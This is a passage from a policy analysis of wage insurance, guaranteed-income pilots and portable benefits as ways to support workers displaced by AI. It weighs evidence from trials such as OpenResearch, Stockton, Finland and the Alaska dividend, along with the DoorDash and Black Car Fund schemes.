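Employers could take advantage of the subsidy too. If an employer cut its offer from $48,000 to $44,000, the borrower would lose only $2,000 a year, because the insurance would cover the other half of the cut. Employers had little chance to do this in the US scheme, because the state paid workers directly and employers generally did not know who was claiming. They would know if a national scheme covered everyone who had recently taken a pay cut.

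Some of this transfer might be useful. Brookings' *Insuring America's Workers in a New Era of Offshoring* argues that wage insurance helps employers with the cost of hiring and training people from other industries. A lower starting wage is reasonable when a former claims adjuster needs six months to learn the job, but harder to defend when the new employee already has the skills.

A cap on total payments limits both problems. Once a worker is certain to receive the full $10,000, a lower wage brings the money sooner but does not increase it, so the worker has little reason to prefer a lower-paid job and the employer has less room to cut the offer. However, the cap also means that people with the largest losses get the least help relative to what they have lost.

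### No job, or a permanent loss

Wage insurance pays nothing to people who cannot find work. About a fifth of the workers just too young for the US scheme did not find a job within four years, and eligibility for wage insurance made almost no difference to that share. Wage insurance can therefore supplement unemployment benefits but not replace them. Voyer suggests adding job-search help, since people who have spent years with one employer are often out of practice at looking for work.

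For people who do find work, two years of wage insurance is short compared with a permanent pay cut. About 44% of Canadian recipients were still drawing the supplement when it expired. Based on earlier estimates of the cost of mass layoffs, the borrower would lose $118,000 or more over 20 years, and $10,000 in wage insurance would cover about 8% of that.

Robert Litan, an economist who has proposed wage insurance since the 1980s, accepts that many laid-off workers will never get their old pay back. He argues in Brookings (2016) that the insurance softens the loss of income and quickly puts them on a new earnings path. The US study gives this some support, since eligible workers were still earning more in the fourth year, after the payments had ended.

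The borrower would still need a smaller mortgage payment, but an insurance benefit that shrinks gradually, as Voyer suggests, would at least avoid a sudden drop in income. The same $10,000 could be paid out over two years, starting at about $830 a month and falling to zero. The share of income going to the two loan payments would then rise slowly from 49% to 59%, giving the borrower longer to refinance or sell.

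### Proposals in 2026

In May, the centrist think tank Third Way proposed federal wage insurance for workers above a certain age who take lower-paid jobs because of AI (Horwitz and Moller 2026, *AI Disruption Plan*). The memo gives the example of a 56-year-old displaced by automation. It does not specify the minimum age, the share of lost wages replaced or the cap, so it gives no separate cost estimate. Higher taxes on investment income would fund the insurance, along with training and a national unemployment benefit.

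Limiting help to people displaced by AI would again require proof of what caused each job loss. Trade Adjustment Assistance investigators could subpoena company records, but they still needed considerable discretion to separate the effects of trade from those of automation. They approved about 61% of applications, and the investigator assigned to a case had an important influence on the result.

In October, Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* proposed a costed scheme to protect workers from disruption by AI. Litan had also argued that the earlier wage insurance proposal was cheap. According to Brookings' *Wage insurance* (2016), it would have cost a small fraction of what the country spends on unemployment benefits, though its cost would rise several-fold in a severe recession. A small addition to the federal unemployment tax on employers would have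 paid for it. Litan acknowledged that it would do little for people who move in and out of low-wage jobs, because they have no large loss to insure.

The cost of a national scheme depends heavily on the cap. If a million people a year received the old US average of $5,600, the scheme would cost $5.6 billion, or roughly $35 for each payroll job in the country. If they had losses like the example borrower's and there was no cap, it would cost $36 billion, or about $225 a job. Chris Farrell, an economics commentator interviewed in *The case for wage insurance to offset future job disruption* (Ben-Achour, Farrell and Schroeder, 2024), would expand the scheme to workers who lose jobs to automation but limit it to those on lower wages to keep costs down. That would leave out many of the office workers now worried about AI.

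*Resilient by Design* proposes a plan that allows for uncertainty about how long the disruption will last. Workers displaced by AI would get longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. A tax on the digital sector would also pay for a small cash benefit for everyone, which the government could increase if jobs became scarce across the economy.

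## Income guarantees and what the pilots measured

Wage insurance needs an old wage to compare with the new one, and unemployment insurance needs a record of covered work. An income guarantee needs neither, so a new graduate, a freelancer and the example borrower could all receive it once their earnings stopped. The basic design choice is whether the payment shrinks as earnings rise.

### A flat grant or a shrinking one

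A universal basic income (UBI) gives everyone the same grant, G:

payment = G

A negative income tax gives the full grant to people who earn nothing and takes some of it back as they earn more:

payment = max(0, G − tY)

Y is earnings and t is the withdrawal rate, the share of each dollar earned that is deducted from the payment. The "max" keeps the payment from going below zero once earnings pass G ÷ t. With a grant of $1,000 a month, payments stop at monthly earnings of $2,000 if the withdrawal rate is 50%, and at $5,000 if it is 20%.

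| The borrower's situation | Monthly earnings | UBI | Negative income tax, 50% rate | Negative income tax, 20% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old job | $7,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $0 |
| No job | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| New job | $4,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $200 |

Without a job, the borrower gets $1,000 a month under all three schemes, which covers 42% of the mortgage and student loan payments. In the new job, the UBI lowers the share of income that goes on the two loans from 59% to 47%. If the borrower put the whole grant towards the loans, it would nearly cover the $1,010 monthly gap left by the pay cut. The negative income tax with the 50% rate pays the borrower nothing in the new job, because $48,000 a year is well above the level at which payments stop.

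The UBI looks better in this table partly because the table leaves out tax. If a new 20% tax on all earnings paid for the grant, the borrower in the new job would pay $800 a month and receive $1,000. The net gain of $200 is the same as the payment from the negative income tax with the 20% rate. In the old job, the borrower would have a net loss of $400 a month. Anyone earning less than $5,000 a month would end up with the same income under either scheme.

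But a UBI and a negative income tax can differ greatly in timing. A UBI arrives in the month of the layoff without anyone checking earnings. A negative income tax that relied on last year's tax return would count the borrower as earning $84,000 and pay nothing, perhaps for a year.

The UBI and the negative income tax also have different effects on unstable pay. If the borrower's new job is hourly and pay drops by 21% one month, earnings fall by $840. The UBI doesn't shrink that fall, but it reduces the loans' share of the month's income from 75% to 57%. The negative income tax with the 20% rate pays an extra $168, so income falls by $672, but the loans still take 67% of that month's income.

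A negative income tax or a universal basic income (UBI) may lead people to work less because they have more income, which economists call the income effect. A negative income tax also reduces what people keep from each extra dollar they earn, on top of any other benefits they lose as their pay rises. The taxes that fund a UBI also reduce what taxpayers keep from each extra dollar.

### Who the trials paid

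No rich country has tested a universal basic income large enough to live on. Nearly every trial has paid a limited group, usually people on low incomes, for a limited time, which makes it a test of guaranteed income. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, counted 122 such American pilots that began between 2017 and 2025 and together paid $481 million to about 41,000 people. The average pilot paid $616 a month and lasted about 18 months. Only 30 of the 122 both chose recipients at random and published results on employment.

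The main trials differ a lot in what they paid and to whom:

| Trial | Who took part | Payment | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| US income maintenance experiments, 1968–82 | About 8,700 participants, including controls, mostly in low-income families | Negative income tax, with various grants and withdrawal rates | Usually 2 to 5 years |
| Finland, 2017–18 | 2,000 unemployed people aged 25 to 58 | €560 a month | 2 years |
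| Stockton, California, 2019–21 | 131 recipients and 200 controls | $500 a month | 2 years |
| OpenResearch, Illinois and Texas, 2020–23 | 1,000 recipients on low incomes; 2,000 controls got $50 a month | $1,000 a month | 3 years |
| Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen, Germany, 2021–24 | 107 recipients aged 21 to 40 who lived alone, and about 1,580 controls | €1,200 a month | 3 years |
| In Her Hands, Georgia, 2022–24 | 654 women with incomes below twice the poverty line, plus controls | $20,400 in total | 2 years |

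Finland's payment was unusual because it replaced an unemployment benefit of about the same value, so recipients were no better off until they found a job. They then kept the €560 on top of their pay. The German trial comes closest to testing ordinary employees, because its recipients took home €1,100 to €2,600 a month when they joined.

In the newest American example, pilots in the San Francisco Bay Area paid recipients about $1,300 a month for a year, with funding from Google. Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026) is an interview with Eli Tan, a New York Times reporter who followed some of the recipients. One, a community college student with a toddler, was also supporting her mother and sister within three months of joining. Other families could afford a birthday party at an amusement park or a dinner out. Tan is right that economic data miss such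 things, but we cannot tell from recipients' stories alone how they would have managed without the money. Local Housing Solutions describes a Bay Area trial that could measure this by randomly assigning cash to some of 450 families who are getting temporary rent help after homelessness.

### How much less people worked

The OpenResearch trial offers the best evidence on how cash grants affect work, because it was large, paid a substantial sum and tracked nearly all participants. OpenResearch is a non-profit research group, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, helped fund the study. Participants' household income averaged about $29,900 before the trial, and the grant raised that average by 40%.

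Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, estimate that recipients were 4.1 percentage points less likely to work than the control group. Recipients worked one to two fewer hours a week, and their income excluding the grant was about $1,800 a year lower. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. For each dollar of the grant, the household's other income fell by about 28 cents.

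Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure. They stayed out of work about 0.8 months longer at a time, on top of an average of 7.8 months, but detailed questions about pay and conditions showed no improvement in job quality. The researchers could rule out a wage gain of more than 58 cents an hour. These results do not support the argument that a guarantee helps people get better jobs by letting them hold out longer.

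This reduction of an hour and a third a week comes to just under two weeks of full-time work a year, which is close to what the 1970s experiments found. Robins (1985), in *A Comparison of the Labor Supply Findings from the Four Negative Income Tax Experiments*, put the average fall at about two weeks a year for husbands and three for wives and single mothers. Those estimates may be too high, because families received less if they reported earning more, and later checks against employers' records suggested that some of the apparent fall in work was under-reporting.

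Other trials found no fall in work, or even a rise. *Removing Welfare Traps* (Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen, 2022) found that recipients in the Finnish experiment worked about as much as the comparison group in the first year, even though a full-time job now paid them considerably more than being unemployed. In the second year they worked about six days more, but a change in the rules for other unemployed people made that comparison less reliable. The German recipients worked about 40 hours a week, the same as their comparison group. In Stockton, the share of recipients in full-time work rose from 28% to 40% in the first year, while the share in the control group rose from 32% to 37%.

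Much of this disagreement is probably noise. Half of the 30 American trials gave money to 151 or fewer people. With 151 recipients and a control group of similar size, the margin of error is about 11 points either way, even if nobody drops out. The Stockton gain falls inside that margin, and a fall as small as OpenResearch's would usually go unnoticed. The 107 Germans are also too few to reveal a drop of an hour a week. Corinth and Mayhew report effects on employment ranging from a fall of 18.9 points to a rise of 20, with an average rise of 0.8. Results from the four trials with more than 500 recipients are closer together and average a fall of 3.2 points.

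The estimated effect on employment also depends on how researchers measure work. OpenResearch's estimate would have been 2.3 points from surveys alone and 6.6 from employers' reports to state unemployment agencies. The 4.1 figure combines the two. Almost all the other American pilots relied on surveys, and those that reported drop-outs lost 37% of participants on average. A large Los Angeles trial lost 55%. If people who had stopped working were less likely to keep answering, these surveys would miss part of the effect.

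The size and length of the payment probably explain some of the rest. The effects in the OpenResearch trial grew over time, so a one-year pilot would have measured smaller ones. But length isn't enough by itself. Baby's First Years gave new mothers $333 a month for six years and did not change their employment.

Supporters read the same evidence differently. Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) reviews more than 40 pilots and concludes that cash "strengthens—not undermines—employment", partly because full-time work rose substantially in nearly 60% of the programmes. The organisation campaigns for such payments and was an early funder of the Stockton trial. Its count gives a pilot with 100 recipients the same weight as one with 1,000, and a rise in work among recipients is weak evidence that the cash raised employment when jobs are becoming easier to find.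 Recipients in OpenResearch's trial also worked more at the end than at the start, but the control group's work increased by more.

Corinth and Mayhew work at the American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right think tank, but they are cautious about their own numbers. Even the best pilots ran during or just after the pandemic. An extra $1,000 a month probably leads some people on low incomes to work less, while most work about as much as before. The City of Alameda's *Rise Up Alameda Guaranteed Income Study* (2026) found a milder response. The 150 people who received $1,000 a month for two years worked about as many hours as the control group, but more of them worked part-time and fewer full-time.

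### Bills, emergencies and credit

For someone with volatile pay, a guarantee could be worth having even if it raised average income very little. West and Castro (2023), in *Impact of Guaranteed Income on Health, Finances, and Agency*, found that monthly income fluctuated by 46% in the treatment group and 68% in the control group during the first year of the Stockton trial. Some of that gap is probably arithmetic, since an extra $500 every month makes any change in pay a smaller percentage of income, but smaller percentage swings still help a household with fixed bills. The share of recipients who could cover an unexpected $400 expense with cash or its equivalent rose from 25% to 52%, compared with a rise from 25% to 28% in the control group.

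Steadier spending is a harder test, because a household has to use the money well to achieve it. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* reports that recipients' spending varied 20% less from month to month than the control group's, with most of the difference in food, bills and personal items. Recipients also reported about 12% more financial shocks, such as losing a job or falling ill, possibly because many used the money to buy cars or move house and then had more repairs to pay for.

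Savings helped with the smoothing, although the balances were small. The median participant had about $450 in the bank at the start. At the end of the trial, recipients had about $800 more than the controls, though that estimate is statistically uncertain. Their largest balance at any time was $2,369 higher than the controls' largest, according to OpenResearch. That difference would cover the example borrower's mortgage and student loan for one month. Recipients tended to build up savings and then spend them. One mother of four drew on hers whenever her husband's seasonal work stopped.

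Another recipient, whom OpenResearch calls Desiree, used the cash to pay the mortgage when her husband lost his job. The family still had to pause some bills and visit food pantries. Desiree thought they would probably have lost the house without the cash, but she felt worse about her finances than when she joined, because she knew the money was about to stop.

The evidence on missed payments is mixed. *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets* (Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) linked OpenResearch participants to their credit files. Recipients' credit scores rose by about six points, but their rates of late payment, bankruptcy and foreclosure did not change, nor did the amount they could borrow. They took on slightly more debt, mostly car loans. The best estimate is that the grant lowered net worth by about $1,000, and the results rule out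 a gain of more than $5,700, a small amount next to the $36,000 each recipient received. A mortgage lender looking at a recipient's credit file after three years would have seen almost no effect of the grant.

Results looked much better in Georgia. *In Her Hands* (Brugger, Davis and Elliott, 2025) reports that 14.9% of the women who received payments were behind on a credit card, compared with 23.7% of the control group. Among recipients, 36.4% could not afford a $400 emergency, compared with 60.3% of controls, and recipients were more than twice as likely to have rainy-day savings.

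These women were poorer than the average OpenResearch participant, so the money may really have helped them more. But the results come from surveys. In a companion health study, *Improvements in stress and sleep following 24-months of Guaranteed Income* by Stanhope, Lewis and colleagues, 40.8% of recipients but only 11.9% of controls took part after a year. If the financial surveys had a similar gap, the few controls who answered might have been unusually short of money. Credit files are more reliable for missed loan payments because they do not depend on who replies, but they leave out most rent and utility bills.

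The timing of a guarantee can matter as well as its amount. The Compton Pledge in California paid half its recipients twice a month and the other half every three months. *Design and Impact of Cash Transfers* (Balakrishnan, 2025) found that after 18 months the frequent payments had improved people's access to enough food, but the schedule made no difference to the other main outcomes. Across both groups, recipients had $333 a month less income than controls, not counting the transfers, and spent $302 less, excluding major purchases such as cars. There were signs that they were paying down debt instead. The *InHerHands Financial Services Brief* (Appalachian State University, 2026) describes a Georgia pilot that paid half the women $850 every month and the other half $4,300 at the start, then $700 a month. The larger first payment could clear arrears, while the level payments would be better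 for someone whose hours change every week.

A single payment seems to do much less. In *How effective is more money*, Jaroszewicz, Hauser and colleagues gave randomly chosen Americans in poverty $500, $2,000 or nothing. Those who got money spent more, but did not report better finances or health over the following 15 weeks.

Effects beyond household finances are rare even in the longer pilots. *Guaranteed Income In The Wild* (Landry, 2024) discusses possible reasons for this. The OpenResearch trial found no significant change in physical health, and its gains in mental wellbeing lasted about a year.

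### After the payments stop

A grant that lasts two or three years may only postpone trouble for a borrower whose loss of pay is permanent. In the OpenResearch trial, recipients felt more financially secure than controls in the first year. The gap was slightly smaller in the second year and close to zero by the third, even though recipients were still receiving $1,000 a month. Some had begun to look for work before the payments ended. Afterwards, the gaps in employment and earnings between recipients and controls narrowed and were no longer statistically significant.

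Smaller pilots show a similar pattern. Long Beach, California, paid families $500 a month for a year and found that the benefits began to fade within two months of the last payment. The city treats this as further evidence that the cash worked, while a sceptic could say that a year of cash did not put these families on a better path. Both readings are reasonable, but the sceptic's matters more for a family facing a permanent loss of income.

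A 2026 evaluation of In Her Hands examines the women's finances about 18 months after the final payment. Because the programme chose recipients at random, the evaluation can still compare them with similar women who received nothing. UBI piloters network (2026), in *Newsletter 31*, describes the method but not the results. The researchers combined a survey and interviews with monthly Equifax credit records for both groups, from before the programme until after it ended. The credit records avoid the problem of low survey response rates, and the researchers can use them to check whether the women who reported fewer late card payments really had fewer, and whether the difference lasted.

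The longest follow-up is much less encouraging. In *The Long-Term Effects of Cash Assistance*, Price and Song (2018) used Social Security records to trace people from the Seattle and Denver income maintenance experiment four decades later. Adults who had received payments in the 1970s earned an average of $1,800 a year less after the experiment ended than those who had not, and most of the difference arose between the ages of 50 and 60. They were also more likely to apply for disability benefits. The children of the two groups fared about the same. A few years of payments would not normally be expected to have an effect that appears mostly decades later, so this result needs confirming. The OpenResearch team has asked participants for permission to follow their records for 30 years.

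### Alaska's permanent dividend

Alaska has sent almost every resident, including children, an equal payment nearly every year since 1982. The money comes from a state fund that invests oil revenue. The dividend is the best American evidence on a payment that is both universal and permanent, but it is small. It is paid once a year, and in 2019 it was $1,606, or $134 a month. The full $1,606 would cover about three weeks of the example borrower's payments on the two loans.

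Jones and Marinescu (2022, *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*) compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had similar job markets before Alaska began paying residents a yearly dividend in 1982. The dividend had no effect on the share of people in work but raised part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. One likely explanation is that some people worked less while others found jobs because residents spent their dividends in local shops and restaurants. A pilot that pays 150 people in a city cannot detect jobs created by this spending.

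Feinberg and Kuehn (2018), in *Guaranteed Nonlabor Income and Labor Supply*, did find that Alaskans worked less. They estimated that a 10% rise in income from the dividend reduced work by up to about 1.5% for men and 1.8% for married women. Even these larger estimates are modest, but either result is hard to apply to a payment seven times as large, because people who would not leave a job for $134 a month might do so for $1,000.

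### What a short pilot leaves untested

A pilot can't show how a universal grant would affect prices. If one tenant in a thousand receives $1,000 a month, landlords have no reason to raise rents. If every tenant does, in a city that builds few homes, landlords will probably capture some of the grant. The best evidence on prices comes from rural Kenya, where *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) found that one-off payments worth about 15% of the local economy raised prices by only about 0.1%. This result is reassuring about food and everyday goods, but less so about housing in Boston or San Jose.

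Pilots also don't show how people respond to the taxes that would fund a grant, because donors or federal pandemic aid paid for most of the recent ones. Alaska doesn't need such a tax because its money comes from oil, and a public fund that owned AI companies might not need one either. A national grant funded by taxes on earnings would reduce the reward for working among people who gain little or nothing from the grant, and their response could affect the economy more than the recipients' response.

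It is unclear whether people work more or less under a temporary payment than they would under a permanent one. Someone who knows the money will end in three years may keep a job that would be hard to replace, so a pilot would understate the effect of a permanent guarantee on work. But the same person may take unpaid leave or go part-time while the grant lasts, so the pilot would overstate it. A permanent guarantee might also persuade more people to retrain or banks to lend more, though the OpenResearch credit files show no sign that banks would.

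The evidence is weakest for mass displacement, the condition that matters most here, because most recent pilots took place while employers were hiring. If a large occupation collapsed, a person who stopped looking for work might leave a vacancy for someone else, and output would then fall less than in a pilot. The grant would also help maintain spending in local shops. Mureithi (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, an article for a network that promotes basic income, reports a version of this spending argument from the futurist Martin Ford, that if jobs no longer provide people with purchasing power, something else will have to. Mureithi also warns that technology companies could use a guaranteed payment to win acceptance of disruption while keeping the ownership and most of the gains.

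The people in most of these trials were also unlike the office workers who may be at risk from AI, because they were young or poor and few had large debts. In the OpenResearch trial, recipients with higher household incomes reduced their earnings more than those with lower incomes. Lottery winners, who are better off on average, reduce their earnings by about 50 cents for every extra dollar of unearned income, far more than OpenResearch recipients did. This suggests that a guarantee generous enough to protect a middle-class mortgage could reduce work by more than the pilots imply. However, most lottery winners keep working even after large wins, according to *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026).

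Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reviewed research on people who live without paid work. Those who retire by choice are generally content, but those who lose a job against their will suffer lasting harm to their mental health and satisfaction with life, only partly because they lose income. The researchers describe cash by itself as "valuable but highly insufficient". People who stopped working in a pilot had usually chosen to, but a laid-off claims adjuster on the same $1,000 a month would not have chosen to stop, and might still want help finding work, which the grant does not provide.

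## Portable benefits for people without a single steady employer

An income guarantee would cover the example borrower whatever work followed the layoff, but most other American benefits depend on having an employer. Suppose the borrower never finds the $48,000 job and instead earns the same amount as an independent contractor, through a delivery app, a ride-hailing app and freelance office work. None of the three would normally provide paid sick days, a retirement plan or injury insurance. Portable benefits belong to the worker and move from job to job, so several payers can each fund a share.

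### Collecting a share from each payer

Each payer owes a set rate on some measure of the work:

contribution = rate × base

Contributions to portable benefits can be based on hours, earnings or the price of each transaction. Counting hours gives low-paid workers as much cover per hour as well-paid ones, but someone has to decide whether a driver waiting for an order is working. Earnings are easier to record, although drivers have to pay for fuel out of theirs. A surcharge on each transaction needs no record of the worker's total income. The money can go into the worker's own account or into a fund that insures everyone.

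| Scheme | Who pays | Base | Where the money goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's Black Car Fund | Passengers | 3% of the fare | Shared insurance fund |
| DoorDash pilots | The platform | 4% of earnings before tips | Worker's own account |
| Singapore | Platform and worker | Monthly earnings on each platform, minus an allowance for expenses | Worker's state savings account |
| Austria | Employer | 1.53% of gross pay | Worker's own account |

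Here is how a 4% contribution would work for the borrower over three uneven months:

| | Good month | Average month | Bad month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery app | $1,500 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Ride-hailing app | $1,500 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Freelance client | $2,500 | $1,500 | $0 |
| Total pay | $5,500 | $4,000 | $2,500 |
| Contributions if all three pay | $220 | $160 | $100 |
| Contributions if only the delivery app pays | $60 | $60 | $60 |

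In the bad month, pay is $1,500 below average. If all three payers contribute, the account holds $380 from the first two months, which covers about a quarter of the shortfall. If only the delivery app contributes, the account holds $120. Over a year, contributions from all three come to $1,920, less than one month of the borrower's mortgage and student loan payments.

### An account or a shared fund

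An account can cover a slow week or a trip to the dentist, but it protects poorly against a long loss of work. Suppose each year one in 20 contractors like the borrower loses all their work for six months. A shared fund that replaced half their pay would give each of them $12,000 and cost $600 a year per member, before administration. A worker who saved the same $600 a year in a personal account would need 20 years to reach $12,000, and would have $1,200 if they lost their work after two years.

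Accounts avoid moral hazard, and nobody has to check why a worker's pay fell. The manager of a shared fund would have to tell a freelancer who could not find clients from one who chose to work less. If joining were voluntary, the fund would also face adverse selection. Injuries are easier to verify than a shortage of clients, which helps explain why the functioning schemes for contractors insure against accidents.

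New York's Black Car Fund is the longest-running American example. A 1999 state law created it to provide workers' compensation (insurance against injury at work) for independent drivers of pre-booked "black cars". Drivers for Uber and Lyft now belong too. Passengers originally paid a 2.5% surcharge, and a later increase to 3% helped pay for dental and eye care, according to City & State (2022). The Fund also pays drivers $300 to take a defensive driving class that the city requires, according to its management in New York Nonprofit Media's *How the Black Car Fund survived COVID-19 and is expanding benefits* (2022).

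Qualifying dispatch companies must join the Black Car Fund, so drivers do not need to sign up and the Fund avoids adverse selection. The Fund reports a membership of nearly 400 companies and more than 130,000 drivers. A federal appeals court has let it apply the surcharge to non-cash tips (Insurance Journal's *New York Fund for Injured Black Car Drivers Wins Surcharge Fight* (2024)). But its main insurance covers injuries, so drivers could not claim on it for income they lost to self-driving cars.

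Singapore combines accounts with insurance. Since January 2025, platforms have had to give drivers and delivery workers the same level of injury insurance as employees. It covers ride-hailing and delivery workers from the journey to a pick-up until the drop-off. It pays up to S$45,000 in medical expenses and full average daily earnings during medical leave, according to the Industrial Arbitration Court's *Strengthened Protections for Platform Workers from 1 Jan 2025*.

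Platforms and workers also pay into the Central Provident Fund, the state savings scheme for housing, retirement and medical costs. The higher contributions are compulsory for younger workers and optional for older ones. Those who don't join must still save for medical costs but don't get the platform's share, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Platform Workers Act 2024 to fully come into force*.

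Compulsory saving reduces take-home pay, which is a problem for people who are already short of money. Singapore's government therefore covered all of the increase in lower-paid workers' own contributions in 2025 and 75% of it in 2026 (Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Platform Workers Bill passed in Parliament to strengthen protections for platform workers*). Contribution rates also depend on income, but each platform bases them only on what it pays, according to Human Resources Online. Someone who splits their work among three apps could therefore end up in a lower band on each. Singapore's scheme mainly covers injury and long-term saving, and does not replace a lost income.

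### What DoorDash drivers did with the money

DoorDash, a food delivery company, has tested portable benefits accounts in Pennsylvania, Georgia and Maryland. The Commonwealth Foundation's *Portable Benefits for Gig-Workers* reports that Pennsylvania drivers could join if they had made at least 100 deliveries and earned $1,000 before tips over three months. Bloomberg Government's *DoorDash-Backed Policy on Driver Benefits Spreads Across States* (2026) and DoorDash's *Flexible Benefits for Flexible Work* (2025) cover the Georgia pilot, and BW Research's *DoorDash Maryland Portable Benefits Pilot Program* (2026) covers Maryland's.

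| | Pennsylvania | Georgia | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers who joined | 4,400 | About 5,500 | Over 4,000 |
| Share of eligible drivers | 23% | Not given | About 20% |
| Amount per driver | Average of nearly $400 over a year | Average of $163 over six months | Median of $157 over six months |
| Used for time off | 32% | 31% | 35% |
| Used for emergencies | 21% | 34% | 25% |
| Used for health, dental or eye care | 10% | 7% | 6% |
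| Used for retirement | 4% | 6% | 9% |

About four in five eligible drivers in Pennsylvania and Maryland did not take the free money the company offered. In Philadelphia, only 17% joined. Drivers had to open an account with an outside firm, Stride, which may have put people off because the sum was small. New York's surcharge avoids this problem because drivers are covered automatically.

The sums were small partly because most drivers did not earn much from the app. A contribution of $157 implies earnings of about $3,900 over six months, or $650 a month. That contribution would cover two days of the example borrower's loan payments. People who drove more received more, and the top 1% in Pennsylvania received over $1,000, according to DoorDash's *New Report Highlights the Impact of Portable Benefits Pilot Program in Pennsylvania* (2025).

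Even a few days' money can be useful to someone who depends on the app. Erica Leslie, a Maryland driver who was living in a hotel, told The Banner that she used her first deposit to take three days off, pay bills, look for permanent housing and see a dentist. Later deposits were smaller, and she took two days off in August and one in September.

The pilots' claims about financial security are less convincing. In Maryland, 74% of the participants surveyed felt more secure because of the programme and 26% felt less secure. The 26% is hard to explain, since the programme gave people money. Some people who had noticed no difference may have had to choose "more" or "less", because the four published answers add up to 100% and do not include "no change". In an early Pennsylvania survey that reported that answer, 67% said nothing had changed and 27% felt more secure. DoorDash ran the Maryland survey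 itself, and only 294 of the more than 4,000 participants answered. None of the pilots had a randomly chosen control group.

### Austria's portable severance pay

Portable benefits can also help employees who move between ordinary jobs. Until 2003, Austrian employers owed severance pay only to people they laid off after at least three years in the job. The payment rose from two months' salary after three years to a full year's salary after 25. About a third of Austrian jobs ended each year, and most people leaving them got nothing, according to *Severance Payment and New Severance Payment Scheme*, which discusses the proposals for reform.

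For jobs that began in 2003 or later, employers instead pay 1.53% of gross salary into an account for each worker, as IESE Insight describes. Workers keep the money whether they resign or lose the job. With a constant salary of $48,000 and no investment returns, the two systems compare like this:

| Time in the job | Old system, after a layoff | Old system, after resigning | New account |
|---|---|---|---|
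| 2 years | $0 | $0 | $1,469 |
| 3 years | $8,000 | $0 | $2,203 |
| 25 years | $48,000 | $0 | $18,360 |

Koman, Schuh and Weber point out in *The Austrian severance pay reform* that the reform covered all employees but lowered the average payment. In *Job mobility and creative destruction*, Kettemann, Kramarz and Zweimüller compared jobs that began shortly before and shortly after the cutoff date, and found that the new rules substantially increased job mobility. This makes sense, since a worker with three years' service no longer gave up a claim to two months' pay by resigning.

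If automation were slowly shrinking a department, portable severance would let people leave early for a better job without losing the severance they had built up. But long-serving workers who stayed until the layoff would get much less than under the old system, a serious drawback for anyone with a mortgage. Employers also no longer face a large bill when they dismiss someone, so they have less reason to avoid layoffs.

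### Contractor or employee?

American law makes it risky for companies to offer benefits to contractors. Courts and regulators may treat the benefits as evidence that the workers are employees, who have rights to a minimum wage, overtime and unemployment insurance. Platforms want a "safe harbour", a law under which contributing to benefits does not count as evidence of employment.

Utah passed the first such law in 2023. Under the Utah Code, contributions must be voluntary, and courts cannot treat an app company's contributions as a sign of employment in workers' compensation or unemployment insurance cases. Tennessee and Alabama followed in 2025, and Alabama also lets people deduct contributions from their state income tax (Del Bene, *Alabama Establishes Portable Benefit Accounts for Independent Contractors*). Georgia's governor signed a similar law in May 2026 (Bloomberg Tax, *Georgia Enables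 Gig Worker Benefit Funds Without Status Change*, 2026). The campaign group Americans for Prosperity also lists Wyoming, Idaho, Kansas and West Virginia among the states moving in this direction (*States Lead the Way on Portable Benefits and Flexible Work*, 2026).

There is little evidence yet that these laws bring workers much money. Shipt, a grocery delivery company, began a pilot under Utah's law in 2024, but did not tell The Salt Lake Tribune (2024) how many workers would benefit. DoorDash ran its Pennsylvania and Georgia pilots before either state had a safe harbour, so companies can contribute without one. Still, a short pilot with the governor's support carries less legal risk than a permanent scheme.

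Senator Bill Cassidy's *Unlocking Benefits for Independent Workers Act* would create a safe harbour across federal law. He introduced it in July 2025, and it went to the Senate committee that handles labour issues. Also that month, a House committee approved a similar bill by 19 votes to 16, and that bill has been waiting for a full House vote since February 2026 (IFEBP's *Modern Worker Security Act*). A companion House bill would go further by narrowing the definition of an employee (Safety+Health's *House committee advances legislation on independent contractors and joint employers*).

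All three bills will lapse unless they pass before this Congress ends in early January, and their prospects look poor. Cassidy is leaving the Senate, and Senator John Cornyn wrote in a post on Votewiser's *Bill Cassidy LA Republican Senator* page that Republicans had lost both chambers in November's elections. The Democrats' October bill on unemployment insurance, which includes a section on employee status, could fare better in the next Congress. The U.S. Department of Labor has finalised its own rule on who counts as a contractor under federal wage law, with examples about platform workers, but a later administration could rewrite it.

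The platforms' best argument is that current law punishes them for offering benefits. Uber's chief executive, quoted in Palagashvili (2023), wrote that each added benefit makes workers less independent in the eyes of the law. Many drivers also work only a few hours a week around another job. DoorDash told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) that its drivers average less than four hours a week on deliveries. Companies that had to employ their drivers might set shifts and turn away people who wanted to work an occasional evening. In Governing's *Why Independent Workers — and the Companies That Hire Them — Need Portable Benefits* (2026), Palagashvili and Jonathan Wolfson stress that a safe harbour forces nobody to take part and needs no new government programme.

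Unions and worker advocates reply that many of these workers should already be employees. Laura Padin of the National Employment Law Project told Bloomberg Government that drivers often earn less than the minimum wage after paying for their vehicles, and called the DoorDash accounts "glorified savings accounts". On this view, a safe harbour lets companies offer a token sum and protects them from owing more. Wisconsin's governor, Tony Evers, vetoed a bill in 2025, arguing that it locked drivers into contractor status without guaranteeing them benefits.

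The arithmetic supports the advocates' point about the size of the contributions. If the example borrower earned $18,000 a year from the delivery app, a 4% contribution would be $720. An employer paying the same wages would owe $1,377 in Social Security and Medicare taxes alone, plus unemployment tax and usually injury insurance.

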